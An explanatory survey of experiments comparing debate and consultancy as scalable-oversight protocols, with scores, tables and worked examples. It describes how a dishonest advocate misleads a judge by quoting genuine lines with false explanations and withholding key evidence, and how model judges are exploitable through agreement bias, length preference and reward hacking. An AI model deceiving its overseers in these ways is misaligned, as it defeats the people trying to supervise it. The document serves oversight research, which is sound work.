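# One Advocate or Two: Consultancy and Debate Before Judges Who Can Be Misled

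## The protocols and how judges are scored

Consultancy and debate are two procedures for questioning experts who may be arguing for a wrong answer. In both, a judge, who can be a person or a language model, must choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question without being able to fully check either. In consultancy, the judge hears one expert, the consultant, defend one of the answers. In debate, the judge hears two experts, the debaters, defend opposite answers. Consultants and debaters, whether human or model, are all called advocates. An advocate is called honest if it defends the correct answer and dishonest if it defends the incorrect one, regardless of what it believes.

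Interest in these procedures comes from AI training. Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the language model trains to score highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A model that knows more than its raters will routinely put them in that position. Researchers call supervising such a model scalable oversight. The difficulty continues after training, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

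### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the fact that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can still assess the result, such as a backflip by an awkwardly controlled robot. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so people would want a system that points out flaws. But a claimed flaw may also be bogus, and so may the reply to it. In debate, two agents keep pointing out flaws in each other's statements until a human can tell who is right.

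In debate, both agents see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and the other agent loses. For example, suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after any one of these statements might have felt sure of the wrong answer. The exchange should end only when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

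Debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honesty wins, and people can then ask it questions directly, without a debate. If it is false, the same training rewards good liars. Irving and colleagues treated the assumption as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They supported it with an analogy to complexity theory and a toy experiment in which two agents, one naming the correct digit and the other a wrong one, revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% with debate.

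In the original game, both agents pick their own answers and may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one agent the incorrect answer instead. Irving and colleagues suggested this for tests, reasoning that if the honest agent beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a well-trained agent would end up honest. Michael and colleagues conceded that their experiment may not have met this condition, because their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have beaten the honest ones.

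### One question, heard twice

The example here is an invented science-fiction story of about five thousand words, in which a cook named Pruett smashes his ship's radio. The question is why he does it. Answer A, which is correct, is that he wants to stop the company from recalling the ship before the crew can find a missing shipmate. Answer B is that he wants to hide that he has been selling the ship's stores. The advocates can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question and the two answers. The rules below come from Michael and colleagues.

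In the consultancy, a coin toss gives the consultant answer B. The consultant and the judge alternate speeches, and the consultant may write up to 1,500 characters at a time. Up to 500 of those may be verified quotations, which are copied word for word from the story and highlighted by the interface so that the judge knows they are genuine. The consultant quotes a line in which Pruett counts a roll of banknotes and hides it under the flour bin, then adds that this is what he got for the stores. The highlighting shows the judge only that the quoted line is genuine. The consultant's explanation is false, because Pruett won the money at cards several pages earlier. When the judge asks where the money came from, the consultant quotes another genuine line, about tins missing from the galley, and leaves out the card game. With every speech, the judge reports a probability for each answer and either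 continues or stops. This judge stops at 70% for B.

In a debate on the same question, the judge begins by recording a probability, presumably close to 50%. Both debaters then write opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each may write half as much as the consultant, so the judge gets the same amount of text per round. The debater for B cites the banknotes. The debater for A quotes Pruett telling the mate that the missing woman will die if the company calls them home tonight. The judge can comment, question either side and update the probabilities, which both debaters can see. The debater for A speaks next, followed by the debater for B. The judge sees these two speeches only once both are in, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away. In this second speech, the debater for A can quote the card game as a rebuttal, which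 is an answer to a specific claim by the opponent. Nobody in the consultancy had any reason to make one.

Here too the judge decides when to stop, and the scoring rule penalizes continuing. The score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to go on. A judge who says 50% at the outset scores −1, and one who reaches 90% on the correct answer after continuing twice scores about −0.25. The judge who left the consultancy with 30% on the correct answer gets −1.74, before any deduction for length. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the deduction discourages them from continuing just to read more of the story. In the actual experiment, a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

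The rules are slightly different for language models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed both protocols at three rounds, had the debaters write simultaneously in every round, and had the judge decide at the end. A program checks each quotation by looking for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and tags it as verified or unverified.

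### Why the consultant gets the wrong answer half the time

A coin toss decides which answer a consultant defends, mostly to make the comparison with debate fair. In a debate with assigned answers, one advocate is always wrong, so knowing that experts are usually right doesn't help the judge. If consultants defended the correct answer 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing with them, without weighing their arguments. Khan and colleagues instead ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, which gives the same even odds.

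Michael and colleagues also wanted consultancy to represent the worst case of RLHF, where the model is misleading a rater who cannot tell. This is harsher than ordinary RLHF, since a real model may be right far more than half the time, as they acknowledged. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. A finding that debate beats consultancy therefore needs a second baseline, usually the judge's performance with no advocate.

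### What the scores measure

Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right. For consultancy, it is the mean of the judge's accuracy when the consultant has the correct answer and when the consultant has the incorrect one. Win rate, which measures persuasiveness, is how often the judge picks the answer an advocate defends. Computing it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

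It is easy to run the two together, and in consultancy they can move in opposite directions. Let h be the share of cases in which the judge sides with an honest consultant and d the share in which the judge sides with a dishonest one. Then:

- judge accuracy = ½ (h + 1 − d)
- win rate = ½ (h + d)

With h at 95% and d at 45%, accuracy is 75% and the win rate is 70%. Give the consultant some lessons in rhetoric, so that h creeps up to 97% and d jumps to 75%. The win rate is now 86% and accuracy has dropped to 61%. (These numbers are made up.)

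When two copies of one model debate, one always wins, so their average win rate is always 50%, and the judge's accuracy is the honest copy's win rate. To compare how persuasive different models are, Khan and colleagues had them debate each other, swapped their answers so that neither got the easier side, and averaged the results. They converted these results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

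Whether 80% accuracy is good depends on the question. The floor is the accuracy of an unassisted judge, who sees only the question and the answer options, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who has the full text. Khan and colleagues reported how much of the gap between the two a protocol closes. If the unassisted judge gets 50%, the judge with the text gets 90% and debate gets 80%, then debate has closed three quarters of the gap. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured the floor differently, by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it.

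### Hidden texts and visible problems

Pruett's story is an example of a hidden-text task, in which the advocates can read a source that the judge sees only through quotations. The design goes back to Irving and colleagues. They had no AI system more capable than people at most tasks, so they proposed imitating one by giving the debaters information the judge lacks. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Fiction suits these tasks because the judge cannot have learned the answer elsewhere.

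Verified quotations make such a task possible. Irving and colleagues observed that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Similarly, Khan and colleagues noted that a dishonest debater who was free to invent quotations could make up a whole alternative story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell.

In a visible-problem task, the judge sees everything the advocates see and is weaker only in skill or knowledge. Kenton and colleagues argued for moving toward such tasks, because a system that surpasses its supervisors will differ from them in reasoning as well as in what it has read. They tested mathematics, coding, logic, science questions and questions about images alongside hidden-text tasks. Visible-problem tasks are closer to the problem people worry about, but performance on them is harder to measure. The judge can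 ignore the advocates and solve the problem alone, so the unassisted score may already be high. Khan and colleagues also found that models arguing for a wrong answer on such questions often conceded, which they attributed to honesty training. If the dishonest side always concedes, judge accuracy is 100%, but the experiment hasn't tested the protocol.

### Exploitable judges

A judge is exploitable if features of an argument that don't depend on its truth can change the verdict. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns in training to use those features.

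The simplest case is a judge who always agrees with whoever is speaking. In the formulas above, h and d are then both 100%, so the consultant wins every time and accuracy is exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in model judges, which gave credence to quotations tagged as unverified despite instructions not to trust them. In a debate, an agreeable judge cannot agree with both sides, but might still agree with whoever spoke last. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found a lean toward the second speaker, though Kenton and colleagues compared the two turn orders and found no significant difference.

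Some judges prefer longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to aim for 100, 200 or 300 words, a GPT-4-Turbo judge rated the longer versions higher, so they discarded any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Adding a second advocate doesn't fix this, because the wordier debater can be on either side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had the same problem when they trained a model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solutions. Without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem.

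People are exploitable too, though there is less evidence on particular tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 participants model-written debates about detective stories and doctored one side's speeches with extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. The doctored side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Verdicts shifted toward the doctored side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), but no single trick had a statistically significant effect. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so that condition did not isolate the effect of length. The 8.6-point estimate covers only doctored debates that had already swayed at least one of six language-model judges, because the experimenters discarded the rest.

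## What the hidden-text experiments found

The early experiments on hidden texts drew their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about five thousand words. The question writers read the whole text and tried to make the wrong options tempting. Other readers then answered the questions, some after 45 seconds with the text and some with as much time as they wanted. Experimenters can therefore pick questions that hurried readers get wrong and careful readers get right.

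The models in these experiments were GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and others from the same period. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the figures for model advocates and model judges reflect 2023 technology.

### Two null results in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who saw one argument for each answer. They could also look through the story for 90 seconds, so the text was only partly hidden.

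In each task, the judges had the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, so adding the arguments didn't help. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments.

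This null result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The debate did raise accuracy through its quotations, which two advocates with opposite assignments had chosen, and only the advocates' commentary failed to help. Khan and colleagues later found something similar when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

Of the 91 crowdworkers who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. They were no more or less accurate than the rest. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for incorrect ones.

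Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently and never addressed each other's claims. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers attacked the existing arguments, and 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, received the attacks. The judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement and could abstain.

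Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Judges who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the experimenters changed the payments to make abstaining more attractive, the share of wrong answers was nearly the same in both groups, at 13.7% and 13.3%. When abstentions were excluded, the arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

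Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and both averaged above 7 out of 10 on each side. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were attacking. The graders did notice that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation and both answers were defensible, so no debate could be expected to settle them.

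### What the later designs changed

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their own experiment might turn out differently. Their judges could not open the story at all, so they had to rely on the advocates. Judges could also ask questions. And a debate could always go on for another round, so a debater who made a false claim risked having it refuted. In the 2022 experiment, nobody could reply to a counter-argument, so its writer did not face that risk.

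These changes all came at once, so we can't tell from the results which one mattered. There is some evidence that the extra rounds didn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained separate models to argue for one turn and for two, and judges were equally accurate with both. Hiding the story seems more likely to have mattered, because a judge with five minutes and a searchable text can do some of the checking alone, which leaves less for the advocates to contribute.

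The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with having no arguments, and did not test consultancy in either experiment. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and never gave judges the quotations without the arguments. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Arguments may add little to well-chosen quotations, and a judge who must hear from an advocate may still do better with two than with one.

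### Human advocates

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all New York University employees at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The same people served as debaters and judges, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. The questions came from QuALITY-HARD, the subset that most hurried readers got wrong. The experimenters kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

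Between February and August 2023, the participants completed 413 sessions, all with human judges. The advocates were people in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 in 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

With human advocates, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because debaters who had read the story considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong.

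Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less evidence. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story over an average of 2.7 rounds, while consultants revealed 5.8% over 4.0 rounds. The most common cause of mistakes in consultancy was a dishonest consultant withholding quotations, and the extra quotations judges saw didn't make up for the missing ones.

The main weakness is that the conditions did not run at the same time. Debates began in February, but Michael and colleagues did not devise the consultancy condition until June or add GPT-4 until July. The group of participants also changed over those months. This could bias the comparison in either direction. By the summer the judges had a lot of practice with debates and little with consultancies, which would favour debate. But they also had more general experience of weighing arguments about such stories, which would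 favour the conditions added later.

As a check, the experimenters fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between judges. The gap between debate and consultancy was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). That model doesn't account for who was arguing or when. The original test treats every session as independent, although many sessions shared a story and some shared a question. Even if the sessions were independent, the margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about ten points.

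With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This is weak evidence that the protocols are equally good, because the margin of error is about 12 points either way. A ten-point advantage for either protocol would fit the data.

GPT-4 was also a poor advocate. In debates it quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges of its consultancies did better when it was dishonest than when it was honest, so an opponent would have had little to correct.

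### GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate

To make the model advocates more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. The advocate drafted 16 versions of a speech, and a second model kept the one it found most persuasive. The second model was also GPT-4-Turbo but, like the judge, could not read the story. In a debate, the opponent's speech for that round did not exist yet, so the second model saw a placeholder in which the opponent just insisted on being right. Khan and colleagues used the same selection process for honest and dishonest advocates.

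The experimenters recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They did not select for accuracy, because that would have required the correct answers, and debate is meant to work without them. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks, starting on December 20, 2023, and were not told whether they were right.

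Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. Each judge read finished transcripts for some questions and, for others, questioned the advocates live between rounds. Debate's advantage was significant both for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and for live sessions (p = 0.048). Questioning the advocates made no difference to accuracy in debate.

Length might have spoiled the comparison, because two debaters tend to produce more text than one consultant. Khan and colleagues therefore limited each debater to 150 words per speech and each consultant to 300. Over three rounds, both protocols then allow the same amount of argument:

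- debate: 2 advocates × 150 words × 3 rounds = 900 words
- consultancy: 1 advocate × 300 words × 3 rounds = 900 words

Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the experimenters sampled three times as many drafts as they needed. If too few met the limits, they used some of the rejected drafts and truncated any that were too long.

The word limits rule out the total amount of text as the reason debate did better, but they don't equalise how much argument a judge hears for the correct answer. The correct answer always gets up to 450 words in a debate, whereas in a consultancy it gets either up to 900 words or none, depending on the coin toss.

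Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with different prompts, models and word limits, which produced another 2,362 verdicts. Debate also beat consultancy in every one of these experiments that included both. When judges read finished debates, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%.

One of those smaller experiments used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, with no selection among drafts, and debate still outperformed consultancy. This makes the earlier null result with GPT-4 harder to explain, because best-of-16 sampling can't be the whole reason that debate helped in one study and not in the other. The studies also differed in their prompts, judges, questions and fixed number of rounds, and chance could account for some of the gap.

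The 60% figure for unassisted human judges comes from a separate experiment in January 2024, with 480 verdicts on 24 other questions. Judges who know nothing about a story should score about 50% if the two answers are equally plausible. With only 24 questions, a few shared hunches that happened to be right could account for the extra ten points. The gain from debate, from 60% to 88%, is large enough that this hardly matters, but it makes the smaller gain from consultancy less certain.

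Khan and colleagues also gave the 47 questions to language-model judges, which scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unassisted. They ran every verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the unassisted judge and the judge with the text.

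People were much better than the models at resisting a lone advocate. The human judges beat the model judges by 24 points in consultancy and by 12 in debate.

### The two studies side by side

| Study | Advocates | Judges | Sample | Length | Debate | Consultancy | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | Judge decides | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
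| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | Judge decides | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | People | 953 verdicts on 47 questions | Three rounds | 88% | 78% | 60% (24 other questions) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Language models | The same 47 questions | Three rounds | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues did not test unassisted judges, but they recorded what each judge believed before the first speech. In 91% of debates, that starting estimate was between 45% and 55%. The judges' 74% accuracy with a human consultant is therefore well above what they could have achieved by guessing.

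Figures from different rows aren't directly comparable, because the judges, questions and rules all changed between the studies. The table doesn't show, for instance, that GPT-4-Turbo at 88% was a better debater than the students at 84%. It is also partly a coincidence that the gap is ten points with both human advocates and GPT-4-Turbo, since its size depends on how well the dishonest consultants lied.

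Only the comparison with human advocates had skilled people do the lying, but it was also the only one whose conditions ran at different times. The GPT-4 comparison shows little beyond how that model argued with those prompts. The comparison between debate and consultancy in Khan and colleagues is better controlled, because the same judges worked on the same questions in the same weeks. But its 953 verdicts covered only 47 questions. They carry less information than verdicts on 953 different questions would, because a few stories that happened to suit debate would be counted many times.

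The model judges' figures help show whether a developer could automate judging, which large-scale training would require, but they are a poor guide to how people would do. All four comparisons also depend on the judge lacking a text. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from debate in earlier trials where Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge questions with nothing hidden.

### How sure the judges were

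A mistaken judge does more harm when certain than when unsure. Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measured calibration error, where 0 is perfect, by grouping final verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. With human advocates, the error was 0.11 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. With GPT-4, it was 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy.

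Judges in every condition were overconfident when they were most confident. Even in human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

The scoring rule heavily penalized misplaced confidence. A judge who says 50% at the outset and leaves scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by ignoring the consultant and answering 50%, even though they were right 74% of the time. The deduction for continuing lowered their average by at most about 0.2 points.

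Most of the loss in score came from confident mistakes. Before the deduction, someone who is right 74% of the time would average −0.83 by always giving 74% as their confidence, but −1.18 by always giving 95%.

Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and found it was better for debate than for consultancy. Their judges tended to be underconfident in debates, even at high confidence levels, where the judges in the earlier study had been overconfident. One possible reason is that the interface capped confidence at 95%.

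Judges' confidence is useful because a supervisor can discard the doubtful verdicts. When judges read finished debate transcripts, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Out of 100 questions, judges would make about 12 mistakes, and discarding the 35 doubtful verdicts would remove about 8 of them, leaving about 4.

Khan and colleagues repeated this calculation for every possible confidence cut-off, and debate was more accurate than consultancy at all of them. A supervisor therefore could not have made consultancy as accurate as debate by discarding the verdicts judges felt unsure about. Doing so might have made consultancy harmless if judges had felt unsure when a consultant was misleading them.

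The same ordering held when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but its confidence was a less reliable indicator of its accuracy. It was overconfident under both protocols, and it sometimes reversed its verdict just because the two answers had swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident.

Pooling several verdicts on the same question can also reduce mistakes. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Accuracy in consultancy also rose but stayed lower. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, taking a majority of repeated verdicts raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Rereading a one-sided transcript presumably doesn't help a judge who can't know what the consultant left out.

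## How a lone advocate wins with a false answer

In the example of Pruett and the radio, the consultant won by quoting genuine lines, explaining them falsely and leaving out the card game. A dishonest consultant can usually find suitable quotations, because a story of several thousand words tends to contain some lines that fit the wrong answer.

Much of the judge's error comes from the advocate's explanations. Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and commentary, in consultancy as well as in debate. It did worst with commentary alone, because dishonest advocates could then lie more freely.

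### The invoice in *The Cool War*

Michael and colleagues printed transcripts of a consultancy and a debate on the same question. The story, *The Cool War*, is a spy farce in which Pashkov, a Russian agent, has orders to kidnap an American colonel in Stockholm and take his place. The question is why he visits two Cuban agents before the kidnapping and sells them ammunition. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

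The evidence for the correct answer is scattered through the story. While talking to the Cubans, Pashkov pockets one of their invoices. Many pages later, he drops it on the front seat of a stolen car. Later still, an officer tells Pashkov about the Cubans' arrest, their complaint that a fat little Russian framed them, and the invoice in the car.

The consultant argued for the wrong answer, and its main evidence was a remark Pashkov makes to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is genuine and seems to answer the question directly. But a man might also say this to win the trust of people he is about to frame. When GPT-4 debated this question against itself, both sides quoted the remark.

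After four speeches the judge still gave each answer a 50% chance, and asked what a dishonest advocate would quote for the other answer. The consultant replied that the only evidence that came to mind was the Cubans' arrest, and that anyone using it would have to spin it. The consultant then quoted the officer's report up to the discovery of the weapons, where the quotation space ran out. The Cubans' complaint about being framed comes immediately afterwards. The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer.

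By then the consultant had already pasted in the passage where the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. Without the scene in the car, that detail looked irrelevant. The judge asked for a plot summary, which mentioned neither the invoice nor the arrest, and then for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which don't mention the Cubans. After eleven speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence. Even before the deduction for length, that verdict scores −1.32, worse than answering 50% at the outset.

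In the debate, the advocate for the correct answer quoted the Cubans' complaint in the opening speech and the invoice on the car seat in the third. The judge ended 99% confident in the correct answer. Michael and colleagues selected these transcripts to illustrate the difference between consultancy and debate, so the transcripts don't show how often a lone advocate wins with a false answer.

### Why silence is uninformative

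The judge suspected that something was missing but could do little about it. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who sees no contrary evidence may be dealing with an honest consultant who has none to show, or with a dishonest one who is hiding it.

The judge learns little by asking the consultant for evidence against its answer. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% belief that the consultant is honest. Honest consultants always reply that there is no such evidence, and dishonest consultants give the same reply with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a consultant who gives this reply is honest is 1/(1 + q).

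The reply is evidence of honesty only to the extent that dishonest consultants fail to give it. If they always admit the truth instead, q is 0 and the reply proves honesty. If they admit it half the time, the judge's confidence that the consultant is honest should rise to 67%. If they never admit it, that confidence should stay at 50%.

A dishonest consultant can simply say that the text contains nothing to support the other answer. But participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues worked out in their feedback sessions that it can be better to look cooperative, because a suspicious judge may wonder why the question offers an answer with no support. The consultant in *The Cool War* did this by offering a weak piece of evidence for the other answer and dismissing it. This doesn't change the calculation, because an honest consultant would also have something weak to offer. The wrong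 answers in these experiments are tempting because something in the story seems to support them.

### Where the mistaken verdicts came from

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74% and about half the consultants were honest, so judges must have believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. About 19 of the roughly 25 mistakes therefore came from believing a dishonest consultant, and 6 from disbelieving an honest one.

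Both research teams reread the consultancies that judges got wrong and labelled the causes. One mistake could have several labels, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the mistake in consultancy | Michael and colleagues (about 25 mistakes) | Khan and colleagues (about 100 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% |
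| Honest consultant used evidence badly | 20% | 13% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 3% |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 11% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | No such label | 14% |

Judges failed to extract the key evidence in about 14% of all consultancies with the student consultants and 16% with GPT-4-Turbo. The gap between 52% and 74% overstates the difference in how well they hid evidence, because those figures are shares of the judges' mistakes, and the judges in the earlier study made more mistakes of other kinds.

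A weakness of the labels is that the researchers applied them with the story in hand, knowing that the verdict was wrong. Neither team labelled the consultancies that judges got right, so there is no record of how often a judge missed the key evidence and still chose correctly. The tables show that the evidence existed and never came out, but not that it would have changed the verdict.

People also differ in how well they resist a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied a great deal among their 21 human judges when the consultant was dishonest, but when the consultant was honest, it varied about as little as it did in debate.

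### How persuasion limits accuracy

With h and d again standing for how often the judge sides with honest and dishonest consultants, the earlier formulas can be rearranged:

- judge accuracy = ½ + (h − d)/2
- win rate = (h + d)/2

Accuracy depends only on the difference between h and d, and the win rate depends only on their sum. Persuasion that raises both equally therefore makes the consultant win more often without making the judge more accurate. If h is 80% and d is 40%, accuracy is 70% and the win rate is 60%. Raising each by 20 points leaves accuracy at 70% but increases the win rate to 80%.

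At that point h has reached 100%, so any further gain in persuasiveness must come from d, at the expense of accuracy.

This puts a ceiling on accuracy. Call the win rate w, and suppose it is above ½. The best case for the judge is that all the honest consultants win, so h = 1. Then d must be 2w − 1, and accuracy is:

½ + (1 − (2w − 1))/2 = 3/2 − w

A judge who sides with the consultant 60% of the time can be at most 90% accurate. At a win rate of 75% the ceiling is 75%, at 90% it is 60%, and at 100% it is 50%. (Below a win rate of ½ the best case is d = 0, and the ceiling is ½ + w.)

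The human consultants won about 64% of the time. At that win rate their judges could have been up to 86% accurate, but they reached 74%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. That judge could not have been more than 60% accurate, however well it chose which consultants to reject.

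Below the ceiling, accuracy and the win rate can rise together if the consultant improves mainly when defending correct answers. But if a developer rewards the consultant for winning, a one-point rise in d earns the same reward as a one-point rise in h.

### Updating and agreeing

An argument that an honest and a dishonest consultant are equally likely to produce is useless as evidence. A judge who updates correctly stays at 50% after hearing it, but an agreeable judge moves to, say, 95% confidence in whatever answer the consultant is defending.

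Both judges are right half the time when forced to choose, but they differ in confidence. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, ignoring the deduction for length, the first judge scores −1 and the second averages about −2.2. A supervisor can also see that the first judge's verdicts are worthless and throw them out, whereas the second judge's verdicts look like good ones.

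A high win rate doesn't by itself prove that a judge is too agreeable. Suppose 80% of consultancies end with the judge giving the consultant's answer a 60% probability, and the other 20% expose the consultant and end with the judge giving it 10%. The consultant wins 80% of the time, but the average probability the judge gives to the consultant's answer is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, which is how often consultants are right. This judge is well calibrated and 66% accurate. To detect agreement bias, an experimenter has to compare the average probability the judge gives to consultants' answers with how often those answers are right.

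Model judges seem to be biased toward agreeing with the consultant. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, before the consultant was trained to persuade it. The judge was also overconfident, with probabilities bunched near 0% and 100%, so its average confidence in the consultant's answer was far above the 50% that was warranted.

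The experimenters therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. The new judge sided with the least trained consultant 36% of the time and with the most trained one about half the time, so it no longer favored the consultant. Its accuracy in consultancy still averaged only 68%, well below the maximum possible at those win rates. A judge trained not to agree too readily still lacks the evidence that the consultant left out.

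### Consultants who lie badly

In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right in 87% of GPT-4's dishonest consultancies and only 74% of its honest ones. In the notation above, h was 74% and d was 13%, which gives a win rate of about 44%.

The researchers' explanation is that a judge who catches the consultant in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other side, knows it has been told to defend the wrong answer. An honest consultant can't offer equally conclusive evidence that it is right, so the judge still wonders whether it is lying. Participants learned to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or discuss the other answer, and it often gave itself away when it was defending the wrong one. In the calculation about silence, q was well below 1.

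But catching these lies took skill. A statistical model of the results estimated that judges differed from one another more in GPT-4 consultancies than in any other condition.

There were only 76 of these consultancies, about 38 of each kind. The margin of error on the 13-point difference is about 18 points, so judges may have done better against the dishonest version only by chance. But human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

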